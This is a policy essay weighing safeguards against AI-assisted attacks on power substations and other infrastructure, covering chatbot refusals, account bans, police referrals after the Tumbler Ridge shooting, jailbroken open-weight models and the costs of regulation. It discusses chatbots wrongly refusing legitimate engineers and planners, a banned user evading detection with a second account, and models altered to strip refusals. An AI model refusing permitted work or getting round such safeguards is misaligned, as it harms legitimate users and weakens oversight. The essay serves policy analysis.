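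When OpenAI's automatic systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ask for a closer investigation or ban the user. After a ban, OpenAI tries to close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. A ban blocks access to only one company's models, which is a modest obstacle for a group like Boko Haram that could use six chatbots.

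OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Attacks on infrastructure fit that test badly. Sabotage of an unstaffed substation damages equipment first and may endanger people only later, for instance if a hospital loses power. A plot may also run for months, as Skyler Philippi's did in Nashville, and be far from imminent for most of that time. OpenAI describes its criteria as flexible because users may not state a target, a method and a date. Its staff might therefore refer such a case anyway, but the published wording doesn't make clear whether they would.

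### Why infrastructure is harder to filter than biology

Developers can identify some specialised knowledge in biology and chemistry that is dangerous in itself. The Frontier Model Forum reports that this is difficult for nuclear security, where the danger is mostly that someone gets past a particular site's protections. Experts at its workshops repeatedly compared the problem to the misuse of AI against critical infrastructure in general.

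A biology filter can screen for particular pathogens and laboratory procedures that few people need to ask about, but there is no similar list of topics for a power grid. Grid engineers, town planners, ambulance services and residents after a storm all want to know which streets a substation serves and how long repairs usually take. These facts become dangerous only when someone combines them for a harmful purpose, so a filter strict enough to withhold them from an attacker would also withhold them from everyone else.

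Filters work better on the parts of an infrastructure plot that are common to other plots. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, for example, models refused requests about explosives far more often than requests about planning. An attacker who needs help with explosives may therefore be refused more often than one who needs help only with choosing a target and a schedule.

Developers could also leave sensitive information out of a model's training data. The Forum says how well this works is an open research question. The approach also seems better suited to narrow subjects, and a model that can search the web would still find whatever remained online. The Forum also suggests that the nuclear industry tighten its own control of sensitive information. If an operator takes a detailed site plan offline before anyone copies it, no model can use it, including models without safeguards. But the public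 would lose some of the openness about nuclear safety that the industry has long offered.

### Refusing the wrong people

A wrongful refusal happens when a model turns away someone with a legitimate purpose. The tests described so far give almost no evidence of how often this happens. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused every question would have got a perfect score. A newer model refused more of GAO's requests when OpenAI reran them, which may be an improvement, but the exercise could not show whether it would also have refused a utility's security manager.

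Wrongful refusals could easily outnumber useful ones, because attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 10,000 people asking detailed questions about the grid is planning an attack. A safeguard that refuses 80% of attackers and 5% of everyone else would turn away about 625 legitimate users for each attacker. That might be justified for information that could help black out a region, but it would not be for information that the attacker could find with a search engine.

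A better test would mix dangerous requests with real questions from utilities, planners and fire services, and publish both error rates. Regulators would need a test like this before setting a minimum refusal rate, since a company can always meet that target by refusing more requests.

OpenAI recently chose to accept some wrongful refusals. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that the company will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when nothing suggests violent intent, and will give all users less detail about past mass attacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the limit on attack details applies whatever the user's reason and even if the details are available elsewhere online.

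An advantage of these rules is that the model doesn't have to infer users' motives. But stadium security planners will get less help, as will adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers. Those adults can correct the mistake by proving their age, though OpenAI has not said how many have to. A similar blanket rule for infrastructure would affect people whose job is to keep the power on.

### What the records are worth

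Chatbot users leave records, so a company can sometimes detect a plot even if its model has already given useful answers instead of refusing. A person who plans with library books and a paper map leaves much less for anyone to notice.

In the worked example, better planning alone raised the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 1.8%. If alerts from AI companies led the police to stop 44% of the groups that used a chatbot, expected harm would return to its level without AI. If the police stopped more than that, chatbots would make the public safer on balance, at least while attackers kept using monitored ones.

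In 2026, an alert from OpenAI to the FBI led to an arrest in Florida. NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend* reports that a 25-year-old man had been describing plans to kill a former girlfriend. The FBI gave the local sheriff's office two months of his chats, and deputies arrested him six days later, in May. They checked on the woman, who had screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a mobile phone, and received eight years' probation.

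His lawyer said he owned no guns, although he had told ChatGPT he did, according to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her. But he did stalk her, and the alert led police to a woman in some danger. The case also shows that chat records are better evidence of what people think about than of what they can do.

Police also request records from AI companies on their own initiative. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. It received 146 in the first half of 2026. Emergency requests rose from 10 to 28 over the same period. These figures show that investigators find the records useful, but they don't show that plots are becoming more common, because chatbot use also grew and the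 totals cover every kind of crime.

### The warning that OpenAI did not pass on

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Most of the victims were at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's automatic systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. OpenAI decided that it had not found credible or imminent planning. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the company required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before making a referral.

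She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI updates alarm systems after murder suspect's ChatGPT use*.

The detection system therefore worked, and the failure came afterwards. It is much less clear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems, and they had once removed guns from her home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. A warning might have led them to look into her case again, or it might have added to their existing concerns without changing what they did.

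British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company should have warned the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Families of victims have also sued. The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI was liable. The company has apologised and says it would refer the same account today under its revised rules.

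Referrals have since increased sharply. OpenAI used to make about 15 to 30 a year, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, but it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, criticised the company for publishing the number without a baseline. The Journal's figure is a rough baseline, but OpenAI has not said how many referrals led to an arrest, a harmless conversation or nothing at all. Its first report on referrals is due in early 2027. Without data on outcomes, nobody can estimate how close detection comes to the 44% in the example.

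### The privacy objection

More referrals also mean more police visits to people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI gave this as a reason for its earlier caution, saying that officers arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family. At a company meeting described by the Journal, investigators wanted to report many more cases, while the legal team argued for more privacy. Staff also debated the case of a Texas teenager who had role-played a school shooting with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since.

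The Texas and Tumbler Ridge cases looked similar to the people who had to judge them. The arithmetic of wrongful refusals also applies to referrals to the police, but a mistaken referral harms the user far more than a mistaken refusal. An engineer who studies how to protect a substation would be annoyed if a chatbot declined to help, but might stop using chatbots for work after a visit from the police.

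Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned that AI companies could become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". People confide in chatbots about illness, grief and anger, and some will stop if they think a stranger may read what they write. Fear of monitoring could also push the more careful plotters to unmonitored models, and AI companies would then be watching mostly careless plotters.

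A reasonable compromise is to set a fairly high threshold for referring conversations to the police and let outsiders check how companies apply it. David Bruno, a cybersecurity expert, makes a similar argument in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026). He thinks reporting every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police, but that the public cannot judge a threshold it never sees. Canada's Bill C-34 would make AI companies publish safety plans for a regulator to oversee. The bill was not yet law in late September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

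### Models that nobody can monitor

Filters, bans and referrals require a company that runs the model and can see how people use it, so they don't work on a private copy of an open-weight model. Refusals are the only safeguard built into the model itself, and altered versions without refusals are available on the same public sites as the originals.

In April 2026, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre showed members of Congress how two AI models, one with safeguards and one altered to remove them, responded when asked to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, and the altered one gave step-by-step instructions, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). The demonstration did not show that the instructions would have worked or that they went beyond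 what a search would find.

The committee also said that extremists are increasingly using such models, but its announcement gave no cases or numbers. Tech Against Terrorism's report that autumn found almost no sign of this.

The best open-weight models in late 2026 come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. In one of the few direct comparisons, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. On average, K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step attack on computer systems, while the most capable American models got to step 28.5.

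The gap probably matters less for planning a physical attack. GAO got its plans from consumer chatbots available in the spring, and the best open-weight models have very likely caught up with those chatbots by now. Even if a law made American companies block every such request, someone able to run a large open-weight model could get the same level of help. The law could still delay access to newer abilities, such as coordinating people and machines at dozens of sites.

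Delaying attackers' access to better models reduces harm as long as models keep getting more dangerous. Suppose that the annual harm AI adds grows by $10 million each year, that a rule perfectly controls closed models, and that all attackers switch to open-weight models six months behind. The rule would then save about $5 million a year while the growth lasted, and nothing once open-weight models had caught up. The assumption that everyone switches is pessimistic, because many attackers will use whatever chatbot is already on their phone, and few people could run a model as large as K3 at home. A rule that binds only some developers would therefore stop casual attackers more effectively than well-resourced ones.

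### Tests before release and duties on hosts

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to agree within months on safety tests that models would undergo before release. Terrorist misuse would have its own category, so developers would no longer treat it as part of cyber or biological risk. The tests would measure separately whether a model complies with a harmful request and whether its help is useful. Specialists in each kind of harm would write the tests and publish the results. This approach would suit conventional attacks on infrastructure, which current rules mostly leave out. That gap is real, although Hadley's organisation builds such a benchmark and would benefit from demand for it.

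Hadley proposes a further test for open-weight models, in which developers would try to remove their own safeguards before publishing the weights, then report the results. If the safeguards came off and the model was highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or none, might be proportionate. In July he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test.

Nearly every model might fail. Hadley himself expects that people will always be able to remove safeguards that sit in a thin layer on top of a capable model. He wants developers to build refusal in so deeply that removing it would ruin the model, but says none has convincingly shown how. Until one does, the decision would rest almost entirely on whether a model counts as capable, and nobody has set a capability threshold for physical attacks. A low threshold would amount to a ban on publishing strong models.

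Such a ban would hurt companies and public bodies that choose open-weight models because they are cheap, private and under their own control. Hadley insists that he is not arguing against these models. Water companies or grid operators may themselves prefer a model that keeps sensitive data on their own computers. A ban would also fail if one capable developer in one country ignored it, since a single release puts a model within everyone's reach. Publishing the test results without restricting release would do much less harm, and governments would at least know how much protection to expect.

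Third, Hadley proposes extending duties to the companies between a published model and its users, such as the sites that distribute models and the firms that run them for paying customers. These firms could check who is running altered models at scale. This looks like the most practical of his ideas for the largest models, because most people who want to use one have to rent the computing power.

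Monitoring by hosts would miss smaller models run on private hardware, and customers can move to a host in a country with looser rules. Some users of altered models are researchers, and Hadley's own benchmark tested two such models. A duty to read customers' conversations would also take away the privacy that leads many of them to choose open-weight models. Checking the identity of large customers without reading what they write would be less intrusive, but it would miss an attacker who needs only a few answers.

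## Regulating models compared with protecting sites and materials

Safeguards on an AI model affect only attackers who use that model, while locked gates, spare transformers and background checks on people who buy explosives work regardless of which model an attacker uses, if any.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure into the use of AI, the initial harm and the impact on society. Rules on models address the use of AI, guards and controls on materials can prevent the initial harm, and quick repairs limit the impact. Homeland Security Newswire took a similar view of GAO's tests, treating chatbot refusals as a first defence and judging that most of the later ones are unfinished.

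### Guarding key substations

In 2014, the year after the Metcalf attack, federal regulators ordered NERC to write a physical security standard for the grid. The standard, CIP-014, became enforceable in October 2015. Owners of high-voltage lines must identify which of their substations could set off a cascading failure if an attacker disabled them, and an outside reviewer checks the list. For each substation on it, the owner assesses the threats and writes a security plan, which a third party also reviews.

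The standard does not prescribe particular walls, cameras or guards, so the cost depends on the site. The $100 million that PG&E set aside after Metcalf is a rough guide to what a large utility might spend. Spread over 20 years, that is $5 million a year, ignoring interest, and customers pay it through their bills.

CIP-014 is meant to prevent cascading blackouts, so it doesn't cover substations whose loss would black out only one county. After the Moore County attack, regulators asked NERC whether the standard should cover more sites. NERC replied in April 2023 that the criteria for coverage were sound, although some owners had assessed their risks poorly. It also doubted that one minimum level of protection for every substation would work.

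That is a defensible way to spend a limited budget, since the country has tens of thousands of substations. But the standard therefore mostly reduces the chance of a rare, very large event and does little about local blackouts. In the invented example used earlier, a $10 billion event has an expected cost of $30 million a year once AI has raised its probability. A standard that halved this probability would save an expected $15 million a year, compared with $5 million without AI. Attackers may also move from a guarded site to an unguarded one, but the grid would then lose a less important site.

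### Spare transformers and faster repair

Large transformers can take years to replace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Manufacturers generally build each one to order, at a cost of millions of dollars, and one utility's spare may not fit another's substation.

Utilities pool some of the risk through an industry programme that began in 2006. Members must sell spare transformers to a member that loses its own in a terrorist attack, but only after the President declares an emergency. In 2015 Congress told the Department of Energy to plan a national transformer reserve, and two years later the department recommended relying on industry schemes instead. In a federal trial in 2012, engineers moved quick-to-install transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them running in under a week.

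By a rough estimate, spares could pay for themselves. If ten of them cost $5 million each and last 20 years, they cost $2.5 million a year before storage. If having them shortened a blackout affecting 100,000 people from five days to two, they would save about $43 million, at the $143 per person per day implied by GovAI's study of grid attacks. The stockpile would break even if it did this once every 17 years. The spares would also be useful after storms and ordinary breakdowns, which are much more common than attacks.

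Spare transformers, however, do not help people injured in an attack, and ten would be too few after an attack on dozens of sites. The saving also depends on the transformer being what delays the repair. Many local attacks damage smaller parts, and the repair then depends on whether the utility has crews and stock nearby.

### Explosives and chemicals

Since 2003, nearly everyone who buys commercial explosives in the United States has needed a federal licence or permit, which involves a background check. The rule adds little cost for quarries and demolition firms, and it helps explain why Skyler Philippi had to ask other people for explosives. It did not stop Peter Karasev from filling his home with bomb-making materials. Attackers can also look for chemicals with ordinary uses, which are harder to control.

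From 2007 to 2023, a second set of rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, protected chemicals where companies made or stored them. About 3,200 high-risk sites had to write security plans, accept inspections by CISA and have staff screened against the government's terrorist watchlist. Over the life of the programme, the screening found more than ten people with possible terrorist links. The programme cost the government well under $100 million a year, although companies paid for their own fences and paperwork.

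The legal authority for these rules expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate because he wanted action on his own bill about duplicated federal programmes. The rules were still not in force in mid-2025. CISA continued to give free advice to companies that asked for it, but it could no longer inspect a site without the company's permission or screen the people who worked there.

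The lapse undermines one of the more reassuring official arguments about AI. In 2024 Mary Ellen Callahan, who then led the DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction, said she had become "more sanguine" after studying the subject. She was talking mainly about chemical and biological weapons. According to GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, her reasons included the difficulty of making a weapon and the chance to stop attackers at several stages. Congress had let the protections at one of those stages lapse months before she spoke.

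Even when fully in force, the American rules covered theft from industrial sites, not purchases in shops. Since 2021, members of the public in the European Union have been unable to buy certain chemicals above set concentrations without a licence, and shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Sellers have to recognise these transactions, and many handle thousands of innocent orders for each bad one. Still, a seller's report could expose a plotter who never mentions the plan to a chatbot or an informant.

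### Drones and published site data

Drones let an attacker reach a site without climbing its fence. Since 2023 a US rule has required most drones to broadcast their identity and position, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated its net cost at a little over $200 million over ten years. An attacker can leave the transmitter off, so the rule mainly helps guards and police to recognise lawful flights and notice the others.

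Congress also told the FAA in 2016 to create a process for keeping drones away from sites such as power plants. The FAA had not finished it by June 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to publish a proposal. Enforcement would also be difficult, because federal law leaves jamming or shooting down drones to government agencies, so a utility's own guards may have to call for help when they see a drone coming.

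Limits on publishing site data, like a model's refusals, target the planning of an attack, but they restrict what an attacker can learn from any source, not just from AI models. The Frontier Model Forum lists facility layouts, transport schedules and the set-up of security systems among the information that nuclear operators try to restrict. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the American grid, already withholds detailed engineering information about energy infrastructure from the public but releases it to people who show a need.

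Limits on publishing site details cost little money, but they reduce openness and do not cover old copies or what anyone can see from a public road. They may still suit the threat from AI quite well, because the reported errors in the plans GAO obtained were about local facts. Without reliable local details, the part of planning that still seems hardest for chatbots would stay hard.

Congress could require more planning of this kind. Senator Mark Warner's Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act, introduced in June 2026, would require CISA to update the protection plans for all 16 infrastructure sectors within nine months to include threats from AI, and again every two years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January unless it passes first.

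### Rules on models, uses or companies

A government that also wants rules on AI has to decide what should trigger them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, compare three answers: the model, its use and the company that develops it. (Dean Ball is an AI policy analyst, no relation to the evidence of Michael Ball on grid security.)

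| Approach | What triggers the duties | What it could do about a substation plot | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model regulation | A property of the model, usually the computing power used to train it | Require tests and refusals before release | Misses capable models below the line |
| Use-based regulation | What somebody does with AI | Punish the attacker, whichever model they used | Usually acts late, and can burden ordinary users |
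| Entity-based regulation | The developer's size, such as its research spending | Cover account monitoring and police referrals as well as models | Misses small and foreign developers |

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to model regulation is that computing power is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The model improved its answers by spending more time working on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less computing power in training than the bill's threshold. Developers can also dispute what counts as training, such as whether to include failed runs or the computing power another model used to generate training data.

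A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would discourage developers from looking for such abilities, and the public depends heavily on what developers find. This would be a particular problem for physical attacks, because companies already have little legal reason to test whether their models could help with them.

Use-based regulation is, in one sense, already in place. The law against attacking an energy facility applies to someone using an open-weight model just as it does to someone using ChatGPT, and it puts no burden on engineers. But a prison sentence does not deter an attacker who expects to die, and police usually need a source of information to discover a plot.

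New use-based rules tend to fall on businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments when AI affected people's access to jobs or services. They think the bill could have covered a small firm that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. The bill was about discrimination, so it would have done nothing about sabotage. A similar law for infrastructure would mostly create work for the water and power companies that attackers threaten.

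Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* argues that current policy lets almost anything count as critical infrastructure, so AI rules based on the term could have a vast scope and no priorities. A law that named electricity substations and nuclear sites would avoid much of this problem. CIP-014 does so by requiring owners to identify the few sites whose loss would matter most.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based regulation, which would apply to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. A covered company might have to report regularly to the government on new abilities and dangerous behaviour in any of its models, so nobody would need to define when a modified model becomes a new one. Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways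 to deal with that.

This approach fits physical attacks better than the paper's examples suggest, since most of them concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and deceptive AI. Many of the safeguards that matter against a substation plot are company procedures. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's systems flagged the shooter's account and the company decided not to call the police. Testing the model before release would not have found that weakness, but inspecting the company's process for referring users to the police might have.

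The difference between the approaches can be smaller in practice. California's SB 53 applies based partly on a model's training and partly on a company's revenue, and its duties mostly concern the company's procedures. Some company-level measures are voluntary. AI executives recently agreed at the White House to new internal controls, outside audits and more board oversight, according to The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026).

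Entity-based regulation would not cover a capable open-weight model from a smaller or foreign developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no very good answer to this. They write that if dangerous abilities spread widely, strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. In that case, they think "massive societal investment" in making critical infrastructure more resilient would be amply justified.

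### The break-even sum

In the invented example, AI adds $51 million of expected harm a year. Counting this risk alone, a rule that halves that harm breaks even if it costs about $25 million a year. The break-even cost depends heavily on how much AI raises the yearly chance of the $10 billion event. The table varies only that increase and keeps AI's contribution to ordinary attacks at $31 million.

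| Rise in the yearly chance of a $10 billion event | Harm AI adds per year | Value of a rule that halves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $31 million | $15.5 million |
| 0.02 percentage points | $33 million | $16.5 million |
| 0.2 points (the original example) | $51 million | $25.5 million |
| 1 point | $131 million | $65.5 million |
| 2 points | $231 million | $115.5 million |

The calculation can also start from the cost of a rule and find how much AI would have to raise the yearly chance of an attack to justify it. A rule costing $100 million a year would be justified if AI raised that chance by about 1.7 percentage points, so that an event expected once in 1,000 years became one expected about every 56 years. At $500 million a year, the required rise is 9.7 points, which would mean roughly one such event per decade. Someone who thinks AI could raise the risk this much should support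 quite expensive rules, but nothing in the record of attacks so far comes close to showing that it could.

Modest rules pass the test more easily. $25.5 million divided among ten developers is about $2.5 million each, somewhat more than the $1.9 million cost of Active Site's laboratory trial. That would pay for regular testing and a few extra investigators, but not for the constant inspections and site licences that nuclear power plants have.

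Besides the cost of compliance, a rule could lead chatbots to refuse legitimate requests. A million such refusals a year, each wasting $25 of somebody's time, would cost $25 million, which is almost the whole benefit of the rule. The benefit would also shrink if attackers switched models. If half the added harm came from people who would move to an open-weight model, a rule that halved the rest would be worth only about $13 million.

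Physical protection reduces the expected harm from all attacks, including the $15 million expected without AI. Quicker repairs that cut the damage from every attack by 39% would save about $25.5 million of the combined $66 million, as much as the rule that halves AI's contribution. With those repairs in place, the rule would save only about $16 million, because there would be less damage left to prevent. So a government can't justify a package by adding up what each measure would save on its own.

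Nobody can yet replace these invented figures with official ones, because the federal assessments that GAO reviewed did not measure the level of risk. FedScoop reports in *DHS needs to beef up government's AI risk assessments, watchdog says* that seven of the 17 assessments partly matched protective measures to risks and ten did not match them at all. They therefore cannot show whether additional money should go to fences, spare equipment or testing chatbots.

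The calculation also gives a dollar of damage the same weight whether it comes from many small attacks or one disaster. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as they do when they insure a house. This strengthens the case for any measure that reduces the chance of the $10 billion event, including CIP-014.

### What the main participants want

Senator Hassan wants Congress to act quickly, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that mandatory testing before release is a possibility. Without a law, she says, it is "a question of when – not if" somebody uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. She is very likely right, if only because so many people use chatbots, but such an attack would not show that the chatbot had made the difference. She could best reply that compulsory tests, with a search engine as the baseline, would measure that difference at a cost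 well within the break-even calculation.

Adam Hadley's proposals for tests before release and duties on hosts more precisely target the way models reach attackers. He also thinks focusing on speculative catastrophes takes money and attention away from the harm terrorists are already doing with AI.

Hadley argues for testing open-weight models before release because a government can't force their withdrawal afterwards. The US Commerce Department was able to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026 because Anthropic ran them itself. They came back on 1 July. The best reply to Hadley is that someone planning to attack a substation can get the help they need from many other sources, so holding back one more model would change little. Hadley's argument is stronger for models with new capabilities.

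GovAI objects only to costly measures designed solely for the $100 billion grid attack, because other dangers would probably require action first. This does not rule out inexpensive measures. A supporter of stricter rules could answer that waiting for another danger to prompt protection is risky, because the resulting measures might not suit the grid.

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 against relying on efforts to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading, because she thinks these abilities will spread as the cost of reproducing them falls. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between leading developers first reaching an ability and many people having it. She argues that society should use that time to prepare defences, such as medical countermeasures for a pandemic.

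One reader of Toner's post replied that attackers may have such an advantage that defenders never catch up, and described how poorly protected many places already are. Another reader disagreed, arguing that if places are so vulnerable and attacks so rare, few people must want to carry them out, and better AI does not obviously change that. Both could be right about different attacks. Small blackouts may be rare because few people want to cause them, as Moore County suggests, while very large ones also require organisation that AI agents might one day supply.

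A more practical difficulty is that protecting infrastructure can take longer than the buffer lasts. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones by some months, so the buffer may last less than a year. A company can adjust a filter in that time and a utility can perhaps build a wall, but the utility may wait years for a large transformer. Work on defences that depend on heavy equipment therefore has to start before anyone sees the dangerous ability. Model rules that lengthen the buffer would help, so Toner's approach and Hadley's can support each other.

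Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also put resilience first. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that models will keep improving quickly. But they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and institutions change, and they think society neglects resilience more than any other defence against AI's risks. Boko Haram's experience partly supports their view of the pace, since the group needed foreign instructors, equipment and dedicated units to make good use of chatbots. However, utilities and legislatures also change slowly, and a terrorist group of 20 people can change its methods faster than a regulator can revise a standard.

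Some people want both kinds of measure. An October 2026 editorial in The Korea Times asked Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous abilities, clarify who is liable for harm and pay for tests of high-risk models. It also asked the executive branch to improve the defences of critical infrastructure and share more information with allies. On the invented figures, this combination does well, because disclosure and testing are cheap and better defences work against every attacker.

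### Could infrastructure share a rule made for other risks?

If biological weapons or cyberattacks already justify a rule on models, extending it to cover physical attacks on infrastructure might cost little. If the extension cost $5 million a year, it would break even by removing about a tenth of the $51 million, much less than a whole system of regulation would have to remove to pay for itself.

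Part of the cost is shared with measures against other risks. A developer that already has secure storage for its models, staff who investigate accounts and a procedure for calling the police can also use them against a plot to attack a substation. A government office that already receives incident reports can take reports of such plots too. Adding a few questions about attack planning to an existing set of tests would also cost little, provided that the testers compare the model's answers with what a web search finds.

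Safeguards built for other risks, such as biology filters, are little use against a plot to attack a substation. Developers would have to build new ones for infrastructure, and these would turn away more engineers and planners. A minimum refusal rate for questions about the grid would therefore be a much greater burden than a duty to test and report, which would add little.

Safeguards against one kind of threat also don't automatically extend to others. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI labs concentrate on cyberattacks, on models that act against their developers' wishes, and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons, and give too little attention to terrorists. The uneven refusals in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot are consistent with this argument. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled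 Terrorism Event* reports that developers and government institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Its nine predictions cover only those three types of attack.

Lawmakers would have to include conventional attacks deliberately, for example by defining the harm by its size. A bipartisan House bill drafted after a cyber incident involving OpenAI would let the Secretary of Homeland Security decide when the government should intervene in an emergency. The triggers include incidents that kill at least ten people or cause at least $100 million of economic damage, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Those thresholds apply regardless of the weapon used. At GovAI's ratio, $100 million corresponds to 100,000 people without power for a week, so the bill could cover a serious regional blackout but would probably miss one the size of Berlin's.

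A threshold like this adds almost nothing to the cost of a law that Congress wants for other reasons, but it applies only after the damage is done. After a conventional attack, the Secretary would first have to find out that an AI model had played a part, which might depend on the attacker's chat records.
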